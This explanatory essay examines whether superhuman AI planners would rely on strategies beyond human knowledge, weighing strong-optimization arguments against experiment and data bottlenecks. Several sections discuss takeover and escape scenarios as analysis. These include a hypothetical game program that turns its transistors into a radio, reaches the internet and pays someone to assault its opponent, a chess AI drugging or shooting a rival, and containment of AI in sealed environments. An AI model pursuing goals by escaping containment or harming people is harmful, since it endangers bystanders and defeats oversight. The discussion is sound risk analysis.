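# Would superhuman AI planners use strategies outside human concepts?

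## What counts as a strategy outside human concepts

Computer programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, and AI companies are now building systems to plan in engineering, software and laboratory research. People who study the risks of AI disagree about what a much stronger system's plans would look like. Some hold the *strong-optimization view* that a powerful enough search for ways to reach a goal will find strategies that depend on facts no human has noticed. Others hold the *bottleneck view* that real-world plans need experiments and data, which take time however clever the planner is, so even a very capable system would mostly use methods people already know.

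The usual illustration is an air conditioner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has used the example several times, with settings ranging from the tenth century to the thirteenth. Suppose somebody asks a person of the tenth century how to cool a house. She understands the problem and has sensible ideas, such as building in a cooler place or, as Yudkowsky suggests in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), running cold river water over surfaces near the room. A visitor then shows her the complete design of an air conditioner. The design is correct, but she has no reason to expect it to cool anything.

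She lacks a few facts, which Hackaday's *Tech in Plain Sight* (2021) summarizes. A compressor squeezes a gas into a liquid, which releases heat that fans carry outdoors. A valve then lets a little of the liquid into a low-pressure part of the circuit, where it turns back into gas and absorbs heat from the room's air. Somebody who does not know how pressure and temperature are related, or that electricity can drive a motor, sees only bent pipe in a box. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, calls this kind of design "magic" because people can look straight at it and still not see why the air comes out cold.

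### Planners, search and feedback

A *planner* is a system that searches for a sequence of actions, or for a design, that reaches a given goal. For example, a car's navigation program is a planner whose goal is to reach an address. Its *strategy space* is the set of all routes to that address, including routes no driver has ever taken, and its *search* is the process of generating and comparing routes. Navigation programs don't examine every route between two cities; they use rules of thumb to discard most of them early. *Feedback* is information on whether a strategy works. The navigation program gets it from travel times stored with the map and, later, from actual traffic.

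Getting feedback is far harder for some problems than for others. Checking whether a chess position is checkmate only requires applying the rules. In mathematics, a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the rules, can verify a finished proof. An engineer can often test a design in a *simulator*, a computer model that predicts what the design would do, but the results will be wrong wherever the model departs from reality. For a new drug or a new kind of cooling machine, someone eventually has to make it and measure what happens.

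A strategy space also contains many more strategies than anyone has thought of. An air conditioner would have worked in the year 950, since compressed gas behaved then as it does now, but people didn't know enough to look for one and didn't have the tools to build it.

### Four grades of novelty

The two sides of the dispute do not always mean the same thing by "outside human concepts." To keep the dispute clear, this section uses the four grades below, each relative to what humans know at a given date. They are not standard terms in the literature.

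A *known method* is a strategy people have already used for the same kind of problem. The historian Foreman, in *Historically Speaking*, lists wind towers, pipes and rotary fans as traditional ways to cool a building. China added water power under the Song dynasty, which began in 960, and Foreman finds no significant improvement for almost a thousand years before the 1730s. Yudkowsky's tenth-century householder would have used these methods.

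A *new combination* is a strategy made of familiar parts that nobody had put together before. In 1734 British politicians asked John Theophilus Desaguliers to cool the overheated House of Commons, and he built a system that combined wind towers, pipes and rotary fans. Anyone familiar with those three parts could have followed a drawing of the system and guessed roughly what it would do.

A *new regularity* is a fact about the world that a strategy relies on and that humans do not yet know. The air conditioner relies on new regularities if the viewer lives in the tenth century. In 1758, according to the reference article *Air conditioning*, Benjamin Franklin and the Cambridge chemist John Hadley wetted the bulb of a thermometer with volatile liquids such as ether, and evaporation cooled the bulb below the freezing point of water. By 1902, when Willis Carrier put the first large-scale electrical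 air conditioning into use, a trained engineer could recognise the effects at work in the drawing. The same drawing was by then much closer to a new combination than to a new regularity.

A strategy is *closed to understanding* if humans could not grasp it even after a full explanation. A chimpanzee in a cooled room can feel the cold air and might learn to press the air conditioner's button, but no lesson will teach it how pressure relates to temperature. Nobody knows whether any useful strategy is as far beyond humans as the air conditioner is beyond the chimpanzee. Following a procedure blindly should not count as understanding it. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, observes that a person could work through all the computations of the chess program Deep Blue by hand, given an absurd amount of time. That person would get the right move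 but might still not know why it was good.

*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) makes the best-developed case for taking this last grade seriously. Wolpert argues that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should have left humans with little more than the abilities that were useful enough on the savanna to justify that energy. If a full science of nature requires some further ability that hunter-gatherers had no use for, humans probably lack it. He also argues that since every other species falls short of understanding physical reality, simple induction predicts that humans do too, though he calls this statistical argument crude. Both arguments concern a complete account of physical reality, and a plan to cool a house or cure a disease requires much less.

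Some evidence from chess points the other way. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and showed four top grandmasters positions that exemplified them. The grandmasters then did better at finding AlphaZero's choices in such positions. The paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, concludes that the program may hold knowledge beyond what humans have, but not beyond what humans can grasp. However, the researchers showed the grandmasters only concepts that they had already taught to another AI system. The experiment therefore shows that humans can learn some superhuman chess knowledge, but it could hardly have found any that is beyond them.

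### Why an unpredictable move need not rest on an unknown fact

Much of the writing on this subject starts from unpredictability, which is easy to confuse with the two higher grades. *Vingean unpredictability*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the inability to predict the exact moves of a better player. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Weaker players, including Deep Blue's own programmers, therefore could not predict them all.

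People who cannot predict a superhuman planner's moves could still predict that it would win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you can do no better than give each a probability of 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both opponents, but your forecast of the game is completely different. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has seen something good that you missed, and you expect to do worse. If RandomBlue makes such a move, you conclude that it has blundered by chance. A perfect reasoner could derive its forecast of the game from the probabilities of the moves. People cannot, so they can hold beliefs about where a strong player's moves lead that are not contained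 in their beliefs about the moves.

Yampolskiy (2019) turns the same thought into a short proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof covers only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. He also distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility.

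Chess moves can be hard to predict even though the rules fill only a few pages and every beginner learns them. Deep Blue's moves were hard to foresee only because the number of possible continuations is enormous. A self-taught program also does not necessarily think in terms foreign to humans. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether human chess concepts could be read off the internal activity of AlphaZero's network and found that many could, although the program had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play.

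Chess raises a borderline case. A program might exploit a pattern that follows from the rules but that no player has noticed. This is a new regularity in a weak sense, since a grandmaster shown the move might not believe in it until somebody explained the pattern. But anyone with enough computing time can confirm it from the rules alone. The bottleneck view would say the air conditioner is different, because no amount of reasoning from what people had written down by the tenth century would have supplied the missing measurements. How far reasoning can replace measurement is one of the main points on which the two views disagree.

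### Uncontainable agents and rich domains

The four grades describe strategies, but Yudkowsky's own terms describe agents. An agent shows *cognitive uncontainability* in a particular domain, relative to us, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot say sharply what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, as Yudkowsky notes, but fully containable in the room, because the novice knows that the program will not reach out and knock the board over.

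A program can be uncontainable because it is more intelligent than humans, or merely because it is different. A program less competent than a human overall may search a part of the strategy space that humans handle badly, and so find strategies nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. If he is right, such anecdotes are weak evidence about what a superhuman planner would do.

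An agent is *strongly uncontainable* if it has strategies that we would not expect to work, even if somebody showed them to us, until we learned further facts. People in the tenth century would have been in this position if shown an air conditioner. In terms of the grades, such an agent can use new regularities. We may need only a few further facts to understand its strategies. Vingean unpredictability alone does not make an agent strongly uncontainable. For example, a club player may not be able to predict a grandmaster's winning line, but can usually see that it wins when shown it with the replies played out.

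Whether an agent can be strongly uncontainable depends on the domain it acts in. A *rich domain* is one that is too large and irregular for humans to search fully, and whose known rules do not firmly exclude surprises. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. A person who knows the basic strategies will always draw against another person who knows them, or against a superintelligence. Chess on the board is too large to search, but its rules list everything that can happen. In a real hall, those rules no longer cover everything, because a player can also distract the opponent, bribe the referee or swap a piece unseen. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

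Known rules can still rule out many strategies in the real world. Yampolskiy quotes the example of trying to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. Chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand where they come from, so they can be confident that no planner, however capable, will find a recipe. Richness is therefore a matter of degree, and it can differ between two goals pursued in the same laboratory.

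### The question stated precisely

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents two intuitions. One is that humans should not expect to understand a superintelligence, just as a dog cannot understand what humans are doing. The other is that a superintelligence's inventions may look familiar because it is subject to the same laws of physics as everyone else. These intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because known laws limit what new regularities can be discovered but do not rule them out. The air conditioner, for example, uses a regularity that people in the tenth century had not discovered, yet it contradicts nothing they correctly believed about water, wind or shade.

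The question has to be narrower for evidence to bear on it. For a given goal, how often would a planner's best available plan rely on a new regularity or be impossible for humans to understand, in which domains, and at what level of capability?

"Best available" takes into account cost, time and the chance of failure. An exotic strategy that needs ten years of testing is a worse choice than a known method that would do nearly as well this month, so the existence of exotic strategies doesn't show that planners would use them. "How often" depends on which goals are counted. The answer could be close to never for ordinary office work and quite different for diseases that medicine has failed to cure for a century. The question also has to specify capability, because a finding about a system slightly better than human experts may not apply to one that is far better. Someone can, without contradiction,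 expect new regularities to be common in materials science and rare in logistics, or rare for this decade's systems and common later.

The answer matters to anyone who has to approve a plan before an AI carries it out, because reviewers judge a plan partly by what happened when people tried similar ones. If the plan uses a known method, they can check how that method has failed before. If it combines known methods in a new way, they can check the record of each part but still have to consider how the parts interact. If it relies on a new regularity, past records may mislead them, because they will compare the plan with others that it resembles only on the surface.

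*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) quotes a wrong prediction about the atomic bomb from William Leahy, an American admiral who was the military's chief of staff in 1945: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and knew the navy's weapons well. But he knew only about chemical explosives, and the bomb consisted of two inert lumps of material that would come together very fast. He could have asked the physicists, who understood why it would work. If an AI planner were the first to find the regularity its strategy relied on, a human reviewer would have no such colleague to ask and would have to rely on the planner's own explanation or on a test.

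## The case that powerful search will leave known methods behind

Supporters of the strong-optimization view rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their writings, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For most real goals, the strategy space is far larger than the part humans have searched.
2. Humans do not know all the mechanisms that could help to reach those goals.
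3. A stronger planner searches more of the space and models more of the mechanisms.
4. Therefore its best strategy will often lie outside what humans know.

The first and third premises are enough to predict new combinations, because a planner that tries more arrangements of familiar parts will find some that nobody has tried. Predicting new regularities also requires the second premise. Predicting strategies that humans could not understand would require a further premise about the limits of human comprehension, which Yudkowsky lists as an open question.

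The premises do not fully support the word "often" in the conclusion. If humans had examined one in every million strategies for some goal, chosen at random, the best strategy would almost certainly be among those they had not examined. But people use what they know to decide where to look, and they keep what works, so the strategies they know are much better than average. Supporters therefore have to show that some unexamined strategies are better and that a planner could find them.

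### What the best-known proponents claim

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) mainly supports the third premise. According to its publisher's summary, the book starts from the observation that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans dominate because of their brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on machines in the same way. The sixth chapter argues that a superintelligence would be able to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. This argument doesn't establish that the superintelligence's methods would be new, because a system could gain such control by applying known methods well enough.

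Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they reason about a superintelligence as people do about a strong chess program. They are confident that it would defeat humanity, which they consider an "easy call," but they do not claim to know its strategy or the technologies it would invent, which they consider "hard calls."

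Their conclusion does not depend on step 4 either. They suggest that even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would outcompete people, since it could copy itself at once, think faster and work around the clock. Holden Karnofsky takes the same position in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He lists plans better than humans could imagine among the things a superintelligence might come up with, then says that the danger does not rely on such abilities. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* remarks that the conquistadors did nothing magical to defeat the Aztecs. A person can therefore reject step 4 and still believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous.

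The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's argument in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* does depend on step 4. He thinks a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that fit human concepts badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines people who serve colonies of ants and may take only actions that ants would recognize. When a deadly fungus arrives, these people can lead infected ants away from the nest. They may not develop an antifungal drug, because ants could not come close to understanding one, and many colonies collapse.

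The story illustrates step 4 but is not evidence for it, because Conitzer assumes an AI that is to humans as humans are to ants. He also suspects that many people who write about controlling superintelligence have something less extreme in mind.

### Why almost every real problem might be rich

Yudkowsky supports the first premise mainly by claiming that almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world interact with many others. He also points out that every game and computer, however simple its rules, exists in the real world.

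Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with a game of chess in a real room. A player who must win could choose moves likely to fool this particular opponent. He could also annoy, drug or shoot the opponent, promise to let him win later games, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In Yudkowsky's most extreme case, a program uses the radio trick from his tic-tac-toe example to get onto the internet, where it builds a smarter agent. That agent develops molecular nanotechnology and rearranges the world so that the program appears to have won.

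Nearly everything on this list is a known method. Anyone who sees a player drug his opponent understands how that helps him win. Only the last item needs technology that nobody has. The example shows that a planner has far more options than those in the rules of a game, and that a reviewer who thinks only about the board will miss the others. It is much weaker evidence that those options rest on facts humans do not know.

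Yudkowsky's precise version of the claim is also weaker than "almost all" suggests. In an article he marked as a work in progress, he says we should give any superintelligence at least a one-third probability of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than reporting whether a mathematical statement has a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. Someone could accept that minimum and still think containability is more likely. The claim also concerns ordinary uncontainability, which does not require any unknown fact.

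Part of the motive for the claim is caution. The draft article *Rich domain* arranges domains in a spectrum from tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as pure games, through tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain and the internet, to the real world as a whole. It advises safety researchers to assume that a smarter intelligence could find the tiniest loophole in their reasoning, and to flag every point where they rely on its having few options. This is sensible advice for confining a dangerous system, since a single loophole could be enough, but it leaves open how often a planner would need a loophole to reach an ordinary goal.

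Two things can interact without giving a planner anything it can use. Yudkowsky's own example is a pebble thrown on Earth, which pulls very slightly on the moon. He doubts that an AI could identify and control any effect of that pull.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* therefore also requires that, for a problem to count as rich, more computing power would yield improvements, large or small, on the best solution so far. Guessing a long random password fails this test, because every wrong guess is equally useless and nothing guides the search. According to the article, even an advanced agent might do no better than a human on a problem like this.

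### What evolution missed

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives some evidence from biology that a long search can miss good designs. Natural selection has kept what reproduced well for billions of years, yet it has left many obvious improvements unmade. In the giraffe, for example, the nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around the main artery of the heart and comes back up. It is about fifteen feet long, so signals take ten to twenty times longer than they need to.

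Evolution cannot easily fix this because rerouting the nerve would take several genetic changes at once, each useless without the others. Suppose a useful feature needs five genes, and each gene is present in 10 percent of a population. If the genes are independent, an animal has all five with probability 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. The feature appears so rarely that selection has almost no chance to spread it, however valuable it is. A human engineer can change five parts of a drawing at once.

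Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to go further beyond nature's designs than humans have, once they can design better and think far faster than humans. Human engineers may well have similar blind spots. An engineer who changes one component of a working product at a time, and sells each version before starting the next, will miss designs that require five changes together. This partly answers the worry about "often," because keeping what works doesn't guarantee that the best design has been found.

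However, the step from evolution to engineering introduced foresight. A better planner would improve on a process that already uses foresight, so the gain could be much smaller. Its designs could also be new combinations of familiar parts, since changing five such parts together does not require any unknown fact.

### Human psychology and the tenth century

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for the second premise. One is that people only partly understand some domains, and his example is human psychology. The mind is complicated, many of its pathways are unknown, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. A planner trying to persuade someone might therefore find methods that no psychologist has described. Psychology suits the argument particularly well because a system that talks to thousands of people a day can quickly learn which approach persuades them, without waiting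 for laboratory experiments.

The blogger Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* describes Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a telephone. It concludes that anyone surprised by this will be even more surprised by a superintelligent AI. That may be right, but Voss used conversation. His success shows that a known method can achieve much more in skilled hands than most people expect, but it isn't an example of an unknown mechanism.

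The other argument is by induction from history. People in the tenth century could not have worked out the limits of what people in the twentieth would do, although both belonged to the same species. Yudkowsky asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. He suggests that for most real-world problems, the best solution well-funded modern science could find would be one that people in the tenth century could not have verified.

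The comparison is strong evidence for the second premise. Every past generation lacked knowledge of mechanisms that later proved useful, and it would be odd if the present generation were the exception. The comparison is much weaker evidence for the third premise, because people in both centuries had the same brains. The twentieth century had a thousand more years of measurements, instruments and accumulated records. Carrier built his air conditioner 144 years after Franklin and Hadley's experiment. If knowledge from experiments made the difference, a planner with a better mind but no new experiments might be more like a brilliant person in the tenth century than like someone in the twentieth.

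Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their supplement. They accept that experiments take time and illustrate this with a shopping trip. A person spends two hours riding to and from the store on horseback and one hour inside. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast.

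They argue that a fast thinker can also shorten the hour in the store. It may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable one. They cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people working on such bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment.

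The project does show that researchers can greatly speed up data collection when they concentrate on it, but the work still took thirteen years. Its scientists also knew from the start what to measure, whereas someone looking for an unknown regularity does not know in advance which measurement will reveal it.

### How much earlier generations could foresee

The tenth century is also a convenient starting point for the induction because it came before modern physics and chemistry. Later generations could foresee more. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions but would not have been helpless.

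Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two examples of people who foresaw a technology. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion. He calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would leave the engine fast enough for a rocket to escape Earth's gravity, but gunpowder would not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. The writer Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early in proposing that three satellites fixed above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world.

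Both men worked from laws that physicists already knew, so the rocket and the satellite were closer to new combinations than to new regularities. Epoch AI admits that it chose these cases to make its point and that a full list of failed attempts might look worse. By contrast, nobody in 1903 could have verified a design for a transistor or an atomic bomb, because both rely on physics that came later. The induction therefore still works from a twentieth-century starting point, but it predicts a mix of some new regularities and many technologies that a well-informed person could have recognized on paper.

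People also disagree about whether a superintelligence would surpass humans the way humans surpassed chimpanzees. The blogger Scott Alexander sets out both sides in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025). A chimpanzee might feel safe from humans in a tree because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Some conclude that a superintelligence would likewise have inventions that humans could never predict. Others reply that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been a one-time gain. They argue that humans can easily imagine starships even though they cannot build them, so a superintelligence might mostly build things that humans have already thought of.

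In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, also from their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that intelligence is not one simple quantity and that abilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, but they see no reason for those limits to lie near the human level. They note that human intelligence also has many limits, yet it still put people clearly ahead of chimpanzees. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines cannot greatly surpass humans. It doesn't refute the starship argument, because a far more capable planner might still work mainly with things people can imagine.

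Alexander looked for evidence by asking o3, an OpenAI model that newer systems have long since overtaken, to work out where photographs were taken. He mirrored the pictures and removed the hidden data from the files, and all but one were private and not online. The model correctly placed a pile of rocks on a mountain in Nepal. It named the right region for a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, and its more specific guess was about 110 miles off. It failed on a college dormitory room and a close-up of a lawn, and it guessed that his old house in Michigan was in Minnesota.

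At first this made Alexander feel like the chimpanzee who sees the helicopter. He became somewhat calmer because o3 seemed to rely on cues humans understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the color of the sky, and because a skilled human player had lost to it only narrowly. The test is small, and the model's explanations may not match how it reached its answers. Alexander suspected such a mismatch when it jumped to one conclusion too quickly. Still, a result that looked impossible to a careful observer apparently came from known kinds of evidence, so astonishment is a poor guide to whether a strategy uses a new regularity.

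### Where known rules set limits

Yudkowsky also lists arguments against strong uncontainability. One is that people sometimes know the rules of a domain very well. For example, they know that chemical reactions can't turn lead into gold. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing the nuclei.

Supporters can reply that this limit applies to a method, not to the goal. Yudkowsky words the example to exclude radioactive materials, because nuclear reactions can change one element into another. A planner whose goal was to get gold could also buy, mine or steal it. Showing that a planner cannot reach a goal would require ruling out every route to it, the same difficulty as in the chess example. But a limit on the method may be enough to judge a single plan. If the plan relies on a chemical reagent to turn lead into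 gold, a reviewer can reject it without knowing anything about the planner.

Yudkowsky's other argument starts from the Fermi paradox: we see no sign of other civilizations, even though the universe seems to have had plenty of room and time for them. If faster-than-light travel were possible, some civilization would have had an even better chance of reaching us, and its absence would be harder to explain. So physicists may still have surprises ahead, but faster-than-light travel is probably not one of them. Yudkowsky calls this evidence weak. It also bears only on abilities that would be visible across space, which excludes a new way to persuade a voter or treat an infection.

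Even Yudkowsky is unsure how much these limits add up to. He asks what probability anyone could reasonably give, under the best conditions, to having truly contained an AI inside a sealed computing environment with no rich output channels. He does not answer, asking only whether it is more like 20 percent or 80 percent.

Unpredictable physical systems also limit what a planner can forecast. Tiny errors in a weather forecast, for example, grow until the forecast is useless. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a reader argues that people also deal with weather by finding ways to handle whatever comes. An expert pinball player likewise keeps the ball where he can control it and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table. This is a fair answer to the claim that chaos would make a superintelligence weak, but a planner that avoids what it cannot predict also has a reason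 to stay with well-understood methods.

### From a strategy that exists to one a planner would choose

The most serious gap in the argument is that a better strategy can exist without a planner being able to use it. The planner must find the strategy and have good reason to believe it will work. Yudkowsky defines an agent as strongly uncontainable only if it can already conceive such strategies and carry them out, so the definition does not establish whether any real planner could do either.

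To explain how a planner would find such strategies, supporters can point to Arbital's condition that more computing power keeps producing improvements. Where that holds, the planner does not need luck to reach a distant solution, because each improvement can lead to the next. But this makes the first premise harder to establish, because a large space is no longer enough. Supporters must also show, for a given goal, that a chain of improvements leads out of the known part of the space and that the planner can tell an improvement from a failure at each step. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that automated researchers could not do this for tasks they have yet to understand.

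Supporters have done little of this work for particular technologies. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI splits this forecast into two claims. The first, which it finds quite plausible, is that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all AI research. The second is that enough highly capable AIs could then build such technologies in a couple of years. This depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which Epoch AI says almost nobody is studying.

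It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do, and estimating how long they would need to build it. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. This method can show that a technology is within reach by routes humans can already describe, but it leaves out strategies that depend on undiscovered facts. It will therefore tend to underestimate a planner if the strong-optimization view is right.

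Even after a planner finds a promising strategy, it may not be confident enough to use it. Suppose the standard drug for a disease cures 60 percent of patients, and a planner designs a new drug based on a mechanism no human has noticed. The new drug will cure 90 percent of patients if the planner's theory is right and nobody if it is wrong. Leaving aside side effects and the value of the knowledge gained, the planner should use the new drug without a trial only if it is more than two-thirds sure of its theory, because two-thirds of 90 percent is 60 percent. If it is less sure than that, it should use the standard drug, even if the theory is correct.

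The threshold depends on how good the known method is. If the standard drug already cured 89 percent, the planner would need to be almost certain that the new drug would work. If no treatment existed, any chance of success would make the new drug worth trying. The argument for unfamiliar strategies is therefore strongest for goals where known methods work poorly.

Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the planner has options besides these two. It could look for a faster test, or take its ten best guesses about the mechanism and design something that works whichever one is true. This can make the experiment unnecessary, but only if one of the guesses is right and a single design can work under all ten.

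The planner's ability affects every part of this calculation. In a comment on *Advanced agent properties*, a reader objects that Yudkowsky switches between describing extremely powerful agents and describing systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. A system of the second kind might search far more designs than any human but judge its own theories no better than a good scientist does. It would then propose many unfamiliar strategies but have good reason to trust few of them until someone tested them.

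## The case that experiments and data keep plans close to known methods

A planner that thinks of an unfamiliar strategy still has to find out whether it works. Writers who see experiments and data as bottlenecks give three reasons why this is hard. Experiments take time, however fast the planner thinks. Information about a method does not exist until somebody tries it. And current AI systems learned mostly from human writing, which describes the methods humans already have.

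Most of these writers want to explain why AI will change the world slowly. That is a separate question from whether its plans will look familiar, and some of them expect unfamiliar plans.

### The world answers slowly

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to transform medicine, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he explains why even a very capable system could not do it in days. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies running at once. Each copy works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer.

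To work out what such a system could achieve, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return on an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, a research project gains little from more intelligence if something else is holding it up. Amodei lists five such things:

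- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that far more computing power would extend forecasts only slightly.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and institutions, such as the rules for clinical trials.
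- Physical laws forbid some things outright, such as travelling faster than light.

Intelligence can loosen most of these limits over time. A biologist might invent a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals, and physicists can build a bigger accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the limits to matter most at first and less later, except for physical laws, which will not change.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because researchers must repeat and improve some experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

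Amodei believes that scientists who are better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds of discoveries comparable to the use of CRISPR to edit genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it this way. If they already had the data they needed and lacked only the idea, a better thinker might have got there much sooner. But one late discovery is weak evidence for hundreds, and biologists spent part of those 25 years learning how CRISPR works.

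Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary that both men reviewed in draft, explains the four stages in their account: researchers invent a method, developers build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage depends on the one before it, but inventors also need to learn from the later stages, because some faults appear only in real use.

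For example, AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers had to learn from trials on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

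More computing power would not have removed these delays. Companies keep much valuable knowledge secret, and workers never write down much of the rest. Learning about drugs or economic policy may require experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of those as they like. A later guide on the authors' website, AI as Normal Technology, adds that such limits would still apply if AI systems began to improve themselves, since many of the limits lie outside the systems.

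Narayanan has also said what would change his mind. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation between him and Ajeya Cotra, Cotra asks whether skills learned in games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work. She suggests, for example, that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real examples an AI needs to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to ten thousand. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer of this kind, or a truly convincing simulation, would count against his thesis. The strongest evidence would be an AI that learned a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory.

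That is a fair test of how much data an AI needs to match people. It would be weaker evidence about unfamiliar strategies, because millions of people already drive and thousands draft legal complaints. An AI could pass and still need to try a method nobody has used to find out whether it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think humans are already close to the best possible performance at some tasks, such as predicting elections, because chance decides much of the outcome. If they are right, no planner could do much better at those tasks, however much time it had. It might still do equally well with an unfamiliar method, but it would have little reason to look for one.

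### Learning what nobody can teach

A slow experiment eventually gives an answer, but an AI that works only inside a data centre may be unable to run it at all.

The blogger bturtel, in a post summarizing the essay *Human, All Too Human*, accepts that an AI might reach the human level by learning everything people know. To go further, it would have to learn things that nobody can teach it. This takes exploration (trying strategies absent from the human examples) and ground-truth feedback (learning from the real outcome whether they worked). A chess program gets both easily, since it can try any legal move and the rules determine who won.

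Reed (2026) develops this argument further in the essay *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*. Reed claims that an AI, like a person, gets good at most tasks only by practising them, and that AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most of what people do. Reed rejects the common answer that future systems will have better *sample efficiency*, meaning that they will learn more from each example, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist, and even a learner ten thousand times as efficient learns nothing from zero examples.

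Data on how a job is done can be missing even when the internet contains a lot of writing about it, because Reed distinguishes writing about a task from a record of somebody doing it. Programs are text, so an AI that reads a large collection of them sees programmers' finished work. Books on negotiation contain advice and anecdotes, but few negotiators publish every offer they made and what it led to. Reed compares learning from such books to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

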